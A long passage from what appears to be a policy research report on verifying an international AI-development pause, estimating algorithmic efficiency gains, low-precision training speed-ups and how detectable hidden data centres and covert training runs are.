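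Several of these assumptions fail for a hidden stock that cannot grow. If supply controls work, the violator cannot buy better chips by waiting, and a larger budget would not help. Algorithms can still improve. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about a proposed agreement to slow AI development, wrote, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". The last row of the table shows the result of applying the same formula to algorithms alone. The limit would be about 17 months if algorithms improve twofold a year, and about 7 months if they improve sixfold.

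Sevilla and colleagues argue that developers who train for too long will lose to rivals who choose a better length. Under an agreement that otherwise holds, a violator may have no rivals and may only want to reach a certain capability as soon as possible. The limit on training length is the same for that goal. If a run would take 24 months today and algorithms improve threefold a year, a violator who waits 8.6 months before starting can finish in another 10.9 months. That is four and a half months earlier than by starting at once, and the chips would spend less than half as long in training.

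An agreement that slowed algorithmic progress would weaken this reason to wait. If algorithms improved by only 20% a year, slow runs of up to about five and a half years could make sense, although the violator would also get less out of the same chips.

A LessWrong reader of *The longest training run* objected that developers regularly save their progress and can resume with improved methods. Sevilla and colleagues allow for new chips during a run but treat the training recipe as largely fixed from the start. If the violator could adopt most improvements midway, it would have less reason to wait before starting. Hardware failures make very long runs harder, though, because a violator without new supplies can replace failed chips only from its own stock.

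If a training run can last roughly 10.9 months at most, a violator would need at least 3,300 H100s for a Llama-sized run. That is well below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites mostly detectable, so a slow run would be a realistic option. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 44,000 chips to finish in the same time, which is too many for the violator to benefit from small sites being hard to detect.

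## Better algorithms and the compute needed for a fixed capability

The durations so far are calculated for a violator who needs as much computation as the original developer did. But the amount needed for a given capability falls every year as developers find better training methods and better data. The algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which this amount falls each year. At a gain of 3×, a capability that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today would take 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. A hidden chip stock that is too small to matter when an agreement takes effect can therefore become dangerous later, even if no chips are added.

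### How researchers measure the gain

The simplest way to measure the gain is to compare how much compute it took to train two equally capable models from different years. If the newer one came out two years later and took a ninth of the compute, the gain was 3× a year. But many developers keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) stop being informative within a year or two, once the best models score close to the maximum.

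Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to work with such patchy data. One is to pick a level of capability and track how the smallest training run that reaches it has shrunk over time. The other is to use data from many models to fit an equation that relates capability to compute and release date.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores for predicting standard collections of text. The equation starts from an established relation, in which a model's error falls as its size and training data grow, and adds terms that make each weight and token count for more every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year, which later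 writers usually round to 3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2–6×.

This estimate covers only the main training stage, and it assumes all developers are equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill, who has also studied algorithmic progress, argued that this assumption could have distorted the result and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

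Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the short life of benchmarks by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one common scale. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). k was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. With an average k of 0.168 and a yearly Δb of 0.297, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

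That figure depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4×, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×. Following the most efficient models over time, rather than the most capable ones, gives about 9×.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, Scher drew a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was 16× a year. An average weighted by his judgement of which levels had the best data gave about 60×.

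Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×, which shows how much a few models can affect the result. The 30,000× line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, but Scher accepts that algorithms did not improve tenfold in a week. When he left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the safer figure. He expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Ho and colleagues had tried a similar method in an appendix, found a median of about 10×, and considered it quite unreliable.

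Estimates from single pairs of models differ just as much. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was released seven and a half months earlier and used ten times as much training compute. This implies an efficiency gain of about 40× a year. Epoch AI derives a gain of only 2–5× a year by comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used the same amount of training compute but did much worse on a test of general knowledge.

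More recent work has not narrowed the range. Epoch AI's review estimates the gain at around 10× across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into one of about 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×, but its main input is the falling cost of running a model, which does not necessarily fall at the same rate as the cost of training one. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× (quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*).

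### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's methods and models. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms make to the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Ho and colleagues came closer to measuring frontier progress in 2025, and they left out models they knew were distilled, meaning trained on the output of a stronger model.

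Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of BERT's training compute. Estimates that include distilled models count this as a gain, even though someone first had to train the larger model. Scher defends including them because followers will have existing models to learn from, as would a violator. But Epoch AI notes that distillation does not raise the highest capability a given amount of compute can reach.

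The right estimate therefore depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. The catch-up figures of 10× and above apply if a violator wants to match an existing model. The lower estimates are a better guide if the agreement stopped development before anyone reached the dangerous capability, because the violator would have no model to copy.

Better data may account for much of the measured gain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) points out that Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained older and newer model designs on older and newer text datasets in small runs. They found that the improvements in data mattered more than those in design, but they call it naive to conclude that work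 on the models was unimportant.

Data of this kind can help a violator because some of the best collections are public, and an agreement cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. But training on material that resembles the benchmarks raises scores more than general ability, so a violator who needs a broadly capable model may gain less than estimated.

Some gains are also much larger in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with old and new methods. Most of the changes they tested cut compute by less than half, and by a similar factor at every model size. The exception was the switch from the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, to the transformer, which nearly all developers now use. To reach a fairly high level of error, the transformer needed 7.9 times less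 compute than the LSTM, and to reach a lower level it needed 29 times less. Extrapolated to the large runs of 2023, the saving is about 350-fold.

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold for small runs and 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year, for large ones. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 90% of the large-run gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. Their results suggest that much of what looks like steady invention came from using these two advances in ever larger runs.

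A violator with a fixed number of chips would miss that part of the gain. As the compute needed for its target fell, its run would also shrink to a size where such methods help less. The evidence is thin, however. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, but the conclusions extend to runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also leave out improvements in the later stages of training. Epoch AI adds that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

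### How quickly the training duration shrinks

With a yearly gain of G and an unchanged chip stock, the duration of a run that starts t years from now is

duration after t years = duration today ÷ G^t

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated compute used to train Grok 4, would take 1,447 days, or about four years, on 10,000 H100s. The same chips can perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, so the run could be finished in that time once better algorithms had cut the compute needed 24-fold.

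The last two columns of the table show how this affects inspections every three months, again with a four-month response. They assume an inspection always finds a run in progress. If the violator starts just after an inspection, detection takes three months and the response another four, so the schedule works only while the run takes more than seven months. Once the run takes less than four months, even daily inspections would be too slow.

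| Gain per year | Duration after 1 year | Duration after 2 years | Under 60 days after | Quarterly inspections too slow after | All inspections too slow after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 482 days | 161 days | 35 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 6× | 241 days | 40 days | 21 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 10× | 145 days | 14 days | 17 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 16× | 90 days | 6 days | 14 months | 8 months | 11 months |
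| 60× | 24 days | 10 hours | 9 months | 6 months | 7 months |

A fixed inspection interval therefore works only for a limited time. Inspecting more often extends that time by six months if the algorithmic gain is 3×, and by less than three months if it is 16×.

When detection is a matter of chance, the chance of finding a run in time also falls quickly. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance of detection per day and a 30-day response, a gain of 3× per year lowers that chance from 99% for a run that starts in one year to 73% for one that starts in two years and 21% for one that starts in three.

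A 24-fold efficiency gain helps the violator as much as expanding from 10,000 chips to 240,000, but the site needs no more power or floor space and is no easier to see. To keep the training time at four years, the other parties would have to shrink the hidden stock as fast as efficiency improves. After one year, the stock would have to be down to about 3,300 chips if efficiency improves 3× a year, or about 600 if it improves 16×. If the stock grew during a pause, the training time would fall even faster.

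The four-year starting point is already too long for a well-informed violator. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and it performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Anyone with OpenAI's methods and data could have matched Grok 4 on 10,000 H100s in about 290 days. This also suggests that some of the fastest catch-up rates reflect leading developers using more compute than they needed. A follower can eliminate that excess only once, so a rate of 60× may not last for two years.

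Better algorithms also make the limit on training runs outdated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. A capability that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP would fall below the upper limit after 5.7 years if algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, or after 2.2 years at 16× a year. Training such a model would then no longer be prohibited outright unless the parties had lowered the limit, as Barnett says they would have to.

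### Whether a violator would get the gains

The table assumes that the violator keeps up with the best methods, which requires learning them from others or inventing them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability, while improvements shared across the industry amount to only a 7.5-fold gain over the whole period studied. It concludes that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. A government with a leading AI company on its territory could use that company's unpublished methods, but other governments might be years behind.

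An agreement could try to slow algorithmic progress directly. *An International Agreement* proposes banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Compliance would be checked through interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, among other means. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also thinks a government might struggle to recruit researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, because few people can currently advance the frontier.

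If such restrictions worked, they would preserve far more breakout time than extra inspections could. If they cut the gain from 3× a year to 1.2×, the length of the run would fall below 60 days after 17 years instead of 35 months, and quarterly inspections would remain fast enough for over ten years. If they cut the gain from 16× a year to 2×, it would fall below 60 days after four and a half years instead of 14 months.

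Nobody has tried this, so the evidence that it could work is indirect. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute alone may slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need large runs both to discover the most valuable methods and to benefit from them. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in small trials but fail in large ones. But a violator with 10,000 H100s, enough to repeat GPT-3's training run in under a day, could test new methods at a considerable scale.

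Research restrictions would also come too late for what has already been published, including DeepSeek's recipe, collections of filtered text and downloadable models. Most proposals let people keep using existing AI models, and a violator could use those models to write its training data. Restrictions are therefore likely to hinder a violator less if it is catching up with a known capability than if it needs new methods to go further. Methods also spread more easily than chips, which helps explain why Plan A, the proposal to slow AI development, favours progress through compute over progress through algorithms.

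Barnett warns that enforcement could also fail, because researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate and some governments may be unwilling to open classified research programmes to inspectors. He thinks restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

Tadepalli examines whether AI-automated research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and staff. A hidden project would face similar limits because it could not easily add either. In his model, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the work it does per unit of compute must grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of 2 needed to sustain the acceleration.

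Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations, though he says this figure is not a probability. The result depends mostly on the rate of efficiency gains, which is disputed. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model omits the compute that researchers need for experiments and training, which would be especially scarce in a hidden project.

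Other work also leaves the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that current estimates assume algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, an assumption Gundlach and colleagues dispute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the acceleration without stopping it. Epoch AI's review leans towards the view that a shortage of compute would hold automated research back, but gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year. At that rate, the four-year run would take less than 60 days after just over three months of progress.

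## Newer chips and low-precision arithmetic

Better algorithms shorten a training run by reducing the number of operations it needs. A run also gets shorter if the hardware performs more operations per second, either because the chips are newer or because they calculate with fewer bits per number (low-precision arithmetic). A violator whose hidden chip stock stopped growing when the agreement took effect can speed up its hardware only through low-precision arithmetic, and only in the formats its chips support.

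### H100, Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia has followed the H100 with two generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. Blackwell includes the B200 and the faster B300, and Rubin is now entering full production. The table compares single chips, with peak speeds in PFLOPS (10^15 operations per second).

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 GB | 700 W |
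| B200 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 180 GB | 1,000 W |
| B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 270 GB | 1,100 W |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 1,800 W |

The speeds come from Nvidia's H100 page and its comparison of Blackwell and Rubin. The figures for Blackwell's power limits and the B300's memory come from Verda, a cloud company. Rubin's power figure comes from Nvidia's Vera Rubin datasheet, which assumes it for a four-chip version. More memory per chip lets a developer spread a model over fewer chips, which reduces the traffic between them.

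The table leaves out sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips numbers that developers have set to zero in a fixed pattern. Sparsity doubles peak speed, but ordinary training does not use it. Nvidia advertises the H100's speed with sparsity and Rubin's training speed without it. Comparing the two advertised figures directly makes a Rubin chip look twice as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, when it is four times as fast.

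Converting a stock to H100-equivalents also requires choosing a precision. The next table shows the conversion for 10,000 chips of each type. In the last column, every chip uses its fastest format, which is 8-bit for the H100 and 4-bit for the others.

| 10,000 chips | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At each chip's fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B200 | 23,000 | 23,000 | 45,000 |
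| B300 | 23,000 | 23,000 | 68,000 |
| Rubin | 40,000 | 88,000 | 177,000 |

The choice of precision matters most for Rubin, because most of that generation's improvement came in low-precision arithmetic. From the B200 to Rubin, peak speed rose 1.8-fold at 16 bits and 3.9-fold at 8 bits. Under an agreement that measured chips by their 16-bit speed, 10,000 Rubin chips would count as about 18,000 B200s, although their peak 8-bit speed equals that of about 39,000. A limit on the total FLOP of a training run avoids this problem, because lower precision shortens the run without reducing the number of operations.

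### How training in 8 or 4 bits works

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement, so a chip can multiply more of them each second, but they introduce more rounding error. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's account of its 4-bit method, lists the available values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign.

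The numbers in a training run are often far smaller or larger than these, so the software rescales them in small blocks. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, each block of 16 numbers has its own scale factor, which turns the largest number in the block into 6. If the largest is 0.03, the scale factor is 0.005. A value of 0.012 then becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.010. A value of 0.001 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero. Small blocks limit this loss, because one unusually large number can cause only the other 15 numbers in its block to round to zero.

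Rounding errors do more harm if they are all in the same direction. Nvidia therefore rounds some numbers up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. For example, 2.4 becomes 2 in 60% of cases and 3 in 40%, so the average is still 2.4. Nvidia uses this method for gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. For one of the multiplications, it also mixes the numbers in each block before rounding, which spreads a very large value over its neighbours.

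Some parts of training stay at higher precision. Nvidia keeps the master copy of the weights in 32 bits, since a typical update is too small to register in a 4-bit number. It also runs 16% of the model's main layers in 16 bits, mostly those near the output. When Nvidia tried 4 bits in all the main layers, training diverged, with the model's error growing instead of falling.

### Results in 8 and 4 bits

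DeepSeek showed in 2024, with DeepSeek-V3, that 8-bit training could work for a leading model. It did most of the multiplications in 8 bits, with a scale factor for each block of numbers, and kept the more sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. It had first trained two smaller models in both 8 and 16 bits, on about a trillion tokens each, and the error of the 8-bit versions stayed within 0.25% of the error of the 16-bit versions. Many developers now train in 8 bits.

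Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens twice, once mostly in 4-bit arithmetic and once mostly in 8-bit. The 4-bit model's error was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. This made little difference to most test scores. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did somewhat worse on programming, scoring 57% against 60% on one test, though Nvidia suspects noise explains some of the difference.

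Nvidia has since used the method for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active for each token, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia believes the second is the largest demonstration of stable 4-bit training so far. Training it took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming six FLOP per active weight per token. That is a sixth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B and just over 1% of the estimate for Grok 4.

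Nvidia measured the larger model's loss of accuracy by copying it at three points during training and continuing each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's error was less than 0.4% higher than the copies' error. This is a weaker test than training the whole model twice, because the copies had already learned nearly everything in 4 bits. The run also diverged at one point, but switching to 16 bits did not stop the divergence, so low precision probably wasn't sustaining it.

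It is still uncertain whether 4-bit training works as well for the largest runs. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares methods on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs or for the training that follows the main stage. A violator who wanted to avoid this risk could use 8-bit training, which has a longer track record.

### Peak speed and the speed of a whole run

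A B200 multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, but a training run includes much else. Steps that need higher precision go no faster, and neither do restarts after failures. If a share f of the running time becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole run is

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Suppose the multiplications that can use shorter numbers take 80% of the running time. Moving them from 16 to 8 bits doubles their speed and makes the whole run 1.7 times as fast. Moving them to 4 bits on a B200 makes the run 2.5 times as fast. To double the speed of the whole run, 4-bit arithmetic has to cover two-thirds of the original running time, or 8-bit arithmetic all of it. The formula can slightly underestimate the speedup, because shorter numbers also take less time to move between chips.

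DeepSeek's figures show how far a real run can fall short of the chips' peak speed. Its run performed 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 290 trillion useful operations per second per chip. Meta's chips, which have the same peak speeds, averaged about 340 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's chips had slower connections and its model's design requires more communication, so its run might well have been even slower in 16 bits. But DeepSeek used fewer chip-hours than Meta because its run needed far fewer operations, not because its chips performed them faster.

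For new chips, the available comparisons are mostly Nvidia's own projections rather than measurements, and Nvidia has an interest in high numbers. In its Vera Rubin datasheet, Nvidia projects that Rubin will train models such as Llama 3.1 405B up to six times as fast as Grace Hopper, a product of the H100's generation, with both using 8 bits. Rubin's peak speed is 8.8 times as high. A training run can also speed up by more than the peak speeds suggest if memory or communication was the bottleneck. On its Vera Rubin page, Nvidia projects that Rubin needs a quarter as many chips as the GB200, a version of Blackwell, to train a very large model in a month, while its GB200 specifications imply that Rubin is only 3.5 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic.

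Lost accuracy can also lengthen a training run. Nvidia compared NVFP4 with MXFP4, an older 4-bit format that uses larger blocks and coarser scale factors, by training a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens. The model's error was about 1.5% higher than the 16-bit version's with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 one. At the same rate, closing the gap between NVFP4 and the 16-bit version would take roughly 60% more tokens, which would reduce a 2.5-fold speed-up to about 1.6-fold. Nvidia found that a developer can avoid much of this extra training by doing the last part of the run in 16 bits.

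### What a frozen stock can gain

A hidden stock of H100s can switch from 16 to 8 bits, but the chips have no circuits for 4-bit multiplication. Software can store numbers in 4 bits on an H100 to save memory, but the chip has to convert them to a longer format before multiplying. Later discoveries about 4-bit training therefore won't give H100s the fourfold gain in peak speed that a B200 gets by switching from 16 to 4 bits.

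B200 chips supported 4-bit arithmetic before developers had a well-tested way to train with it. Nvidia described a 4-bit training method in September 2025, and its free software now supports that method. A violator who had hidden B200s before then could have adopted the method without changing the hardware, and could adopt later refinements in the same way. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) tests a modified method on models of up to 7 billion weights. In one comparison, the modification reduces the gap in error from 0.94% to 0.59%. The parties therefore need to count a stock by the fastest format its chips support, even if nobody can yet train well in that format.

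The gain from a shorter format comes only once, whereas algorithmic gains accumulate every year. After a violator has moved all suitable calculations to the shortest format its chips support, further changes to precision can bring only small gains.

New chips still matter because the date of the agreement determines which chips a violator can hide. Repeating Meta's run in 16 bits takes 110 days on 10,000 H100s but 27 days on 10,000 Rubin chips. If signing the agreement a few years later lets a violator hide Rubin chips instead of H100s, the violator gains as much on the first day as it would from 15 months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year.

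Newer chips also matter if some leak into the hidden stock later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes finding all AI chips at a starting date and then monitoring them with cameras in data centres or devices on the chips. This requires the parties to prevent smuggling and secure the supply chain for new chips. The same number of missing chips becomes more serious with each generation. A thousand smuggled Rubin chips would add 40% to the speed of a stock of 10,000 H100s at 16 bits, and 88% at 8 bits. The violator might not get the full gain in a single run, because chips that work in step have to wait for the slowest, but it could give the new chips a larger share of the work or use them for separate experiments.

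### Both gains in one example

Consider a violator with 10,000 H100s and no way to get more. Repeating Meta's run takes 110 days in 16 bits. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a run that starts a year later reaches the same capability in about 37 days. If 8-bit arithmetic also doubled the chips' real speed, the run would take about 18 days:

110 ÷ (3 × 2) ≈ 18

Multiplying the two factors does not count the same gain twice, because the algorithmic gain reduces the FLOP needed, while low precision raises the FLOP performed per second.

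With the earlier assumptions of a 1% chance of detection per day and a 30-day response, the chance of detecting the run in time to stop it falls from 55% for the original run to 6% for the 37-day run and zero for the 18-day one. The 18-day figure is optimistic for the violator, because 8-bit multiplication could at most double the speed on an H100. But any actual speed-up above about 1.2× would make the 37-day run shorter than the response, which also reduces the chance to zero. After a second year of 3× gains, the run would take 12 days even without low precision.

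The violator could also use the gains to make the site smaller. With the six-fold improvement, about 1,700 H100s could finish in the original 110 days, using a sixth of the power.

### Less power for the same training

A site's electricity use and heat can reveal it, and both depend on how much computing its chips do per watt. Newer chips each use more power but do more computing per watt. Ten thousand H100s can draw 7 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling and other equipment. The table shows what it takes to match their peak speed with newer chips.

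| To match 10,000 H100s | Chips needed | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| B200, at 16 or 8 bits | 4,400 | 4.4 MW |
| Rubin, at 16 bits | 2,500 | 4.5 MW |
| Rubin, at 8 bits | 1,100 | 2.0 MW |

Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 at 16 bits. It is more efficient only at low precision, and a real run would probably gain less than the peak speeds imply. Assuming Nvidia's projected sixfold training speed-up instead of the 8.8-fold peak ratio, matching the H100s in 8 bits would take about 1,700 Rubin chips and 3 MW.

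A whole site uses considerably more power than its chips alone. Nvidia (2026) gives a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts (kW) for a system with eight Blackwell chips, or 1.8 kW per chip, not counting cooling for the building. Nvidia's plan for a 100 MW site has room for 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kW per chip with everything included. The 1,700 Rubin chips would therefore need a site of a little over 4 MW.

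A frozen stock gets none of this improvement, because its chips draw the same power as before. For stocks that a violator has yet to hide, better efficiency makes any detection threshold in H100-equivalents outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of about 10,000 H100-equivalents corresponds to 7 MW of H100s. The same 7 MW could run about 3,900 Rubin chips, which amount to 16,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits or 34,000 at 8 bits. If a site's visibility depends mainly on power and heat, the Rubin site would be about as visible as the H100 site.

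## Finding a hidden data centre or a prohibited run

Detection time depends on where the violator trains. If the site is undeclared, the other parties have to find the building before they can learn what happens inside. At a declared site, inspectors may already have instruments in place, and they only need to notice that the chips are doing prohibited work. Simulations suggest that a power meter could do this within hours. For undeclared sites, the available estimates cover how large a site must be before outsiders can recognise it, but not how long the search takes.

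### What a public search has located

Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centres. It counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, share an owner or operator, and run chips specialised for AI. Its researchers collect candidates from news reports, company documents and existing databases, then look for them in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as the features that distinguish these sites. If the images are not enough, the researchers search for documents such as building permits, which often give a more precise address. They then use images from different dates to track construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also treats satellite images as an independent check on public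 listings, which vary in accuracy and completeness.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to judge how much of the world's chip stock outsiders can find. By November 2025, Epoch AI had located sites holding about 15% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in existence. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

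Epoch AI was looking only for the largest data centres, so the 15% does not measure how often it can find hidden sites. The other 85% includes many chips in ordinary sites that it never tried to find. The sites it found were also easier to find than hidden ones would be, because companies that build openly apply for permits and announce their plans. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in any news report, rumour or database. Epoch AI adds that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

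The ownership figures put a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is still too many to be reassuring, because 10,000 H100s, or 1% of that million, could repeat Meta's Llama run in 110 days. Those 10,000 would be 0.05% of the world's stock, so ownership records alone could not rule out a hidden stock of that size unless they were accurate to within one chip in 2,000.

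Koopmanschap and Barten give no detection time for any method, and the share of chips located does not show how long each site went unnoticed. To measure that, researchers would have to search for sites they did not already know about and record how long each one took to find.

### How small a site outsiders can recognise

The threshold of 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to settle the threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort, or an intelligence agency's resources, might reveal smaller ones.

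Cooling is another reason to expect a threshold of roughly this size. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and a 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove it. The site can fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a building that small is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

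Power records become less useful in the same way. A data centre draws a heavy, steady load, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At the smaller size, investigators would also have to rule out many of the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much power.

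As chips improve, more computing fits below a 10 MW threshold. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one large site has 199,000 H100-equivalents using 237 MW, and projects that it will have 904,000 using 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. At the projected computing power per megawatt, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could repeat the Llama run in 48 days.

All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider this range very uncertain and think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site at the upper end, with 100,000 H100s, could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 145 days.

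### When each method gives a new chance of detection

Each month may bring a new chance of finding the site, depending on the detection method and whether the site is still under construction.

| Method | During construction | During operation | When new evidence appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Strong | Weaker | With each clear image, while the site is changing |
| Power records | Weak | Strong for large sites | Mainly when the load first appears |
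| Supply-chain records | Strong | Weak, apart from replacement parts | With each delivery or audit |
| Intelligence | Possible | Possible | Irregularly |
| Whistleblowers | Builders and suppliers | Researchers and operators | Irregularly, or at scheduled interviews |

Commercial satellites can photograph most places at least every few days when the sky is clear. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so weekly images could provide up to a hundred views of a site during construction. Once the building is complete, new images show much the same roof, so analysts who mistook it for a warehouse will probably do so again, and the detection rate may fall close to zero.

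Thermal images can help show whether a data centre is running once it has been built. SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, describes in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* how it used a drone to fly a thermal camera over a 50 MW data centre unit with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling equipment was in place but cold, so SynMax concluded that the unit was not yet running. The site was already known, so the survey did not test whether thermal images can reveal a hidden one. A government suspected of cheating could also refuse permission for drone flights.

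A utility meter records power continuously, but a steady load gives investigators little new information after the first few weeks, so if they overlook it when it first appears, later bills will look just as ordinary. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, and its records do not cover power that a site generates itself.

Supply-chain records are most useful before a site opens. If an agreement tracked all new chips from the factory, the parties would have to find hidden capacity only once, at the start, because no more chips could reach it. But a violator that hid chips before joining has already bought them, so waiting will not produce new records. Investigators can search old sales and shipping records, but they will learn more only by gaining better access or searching harder.

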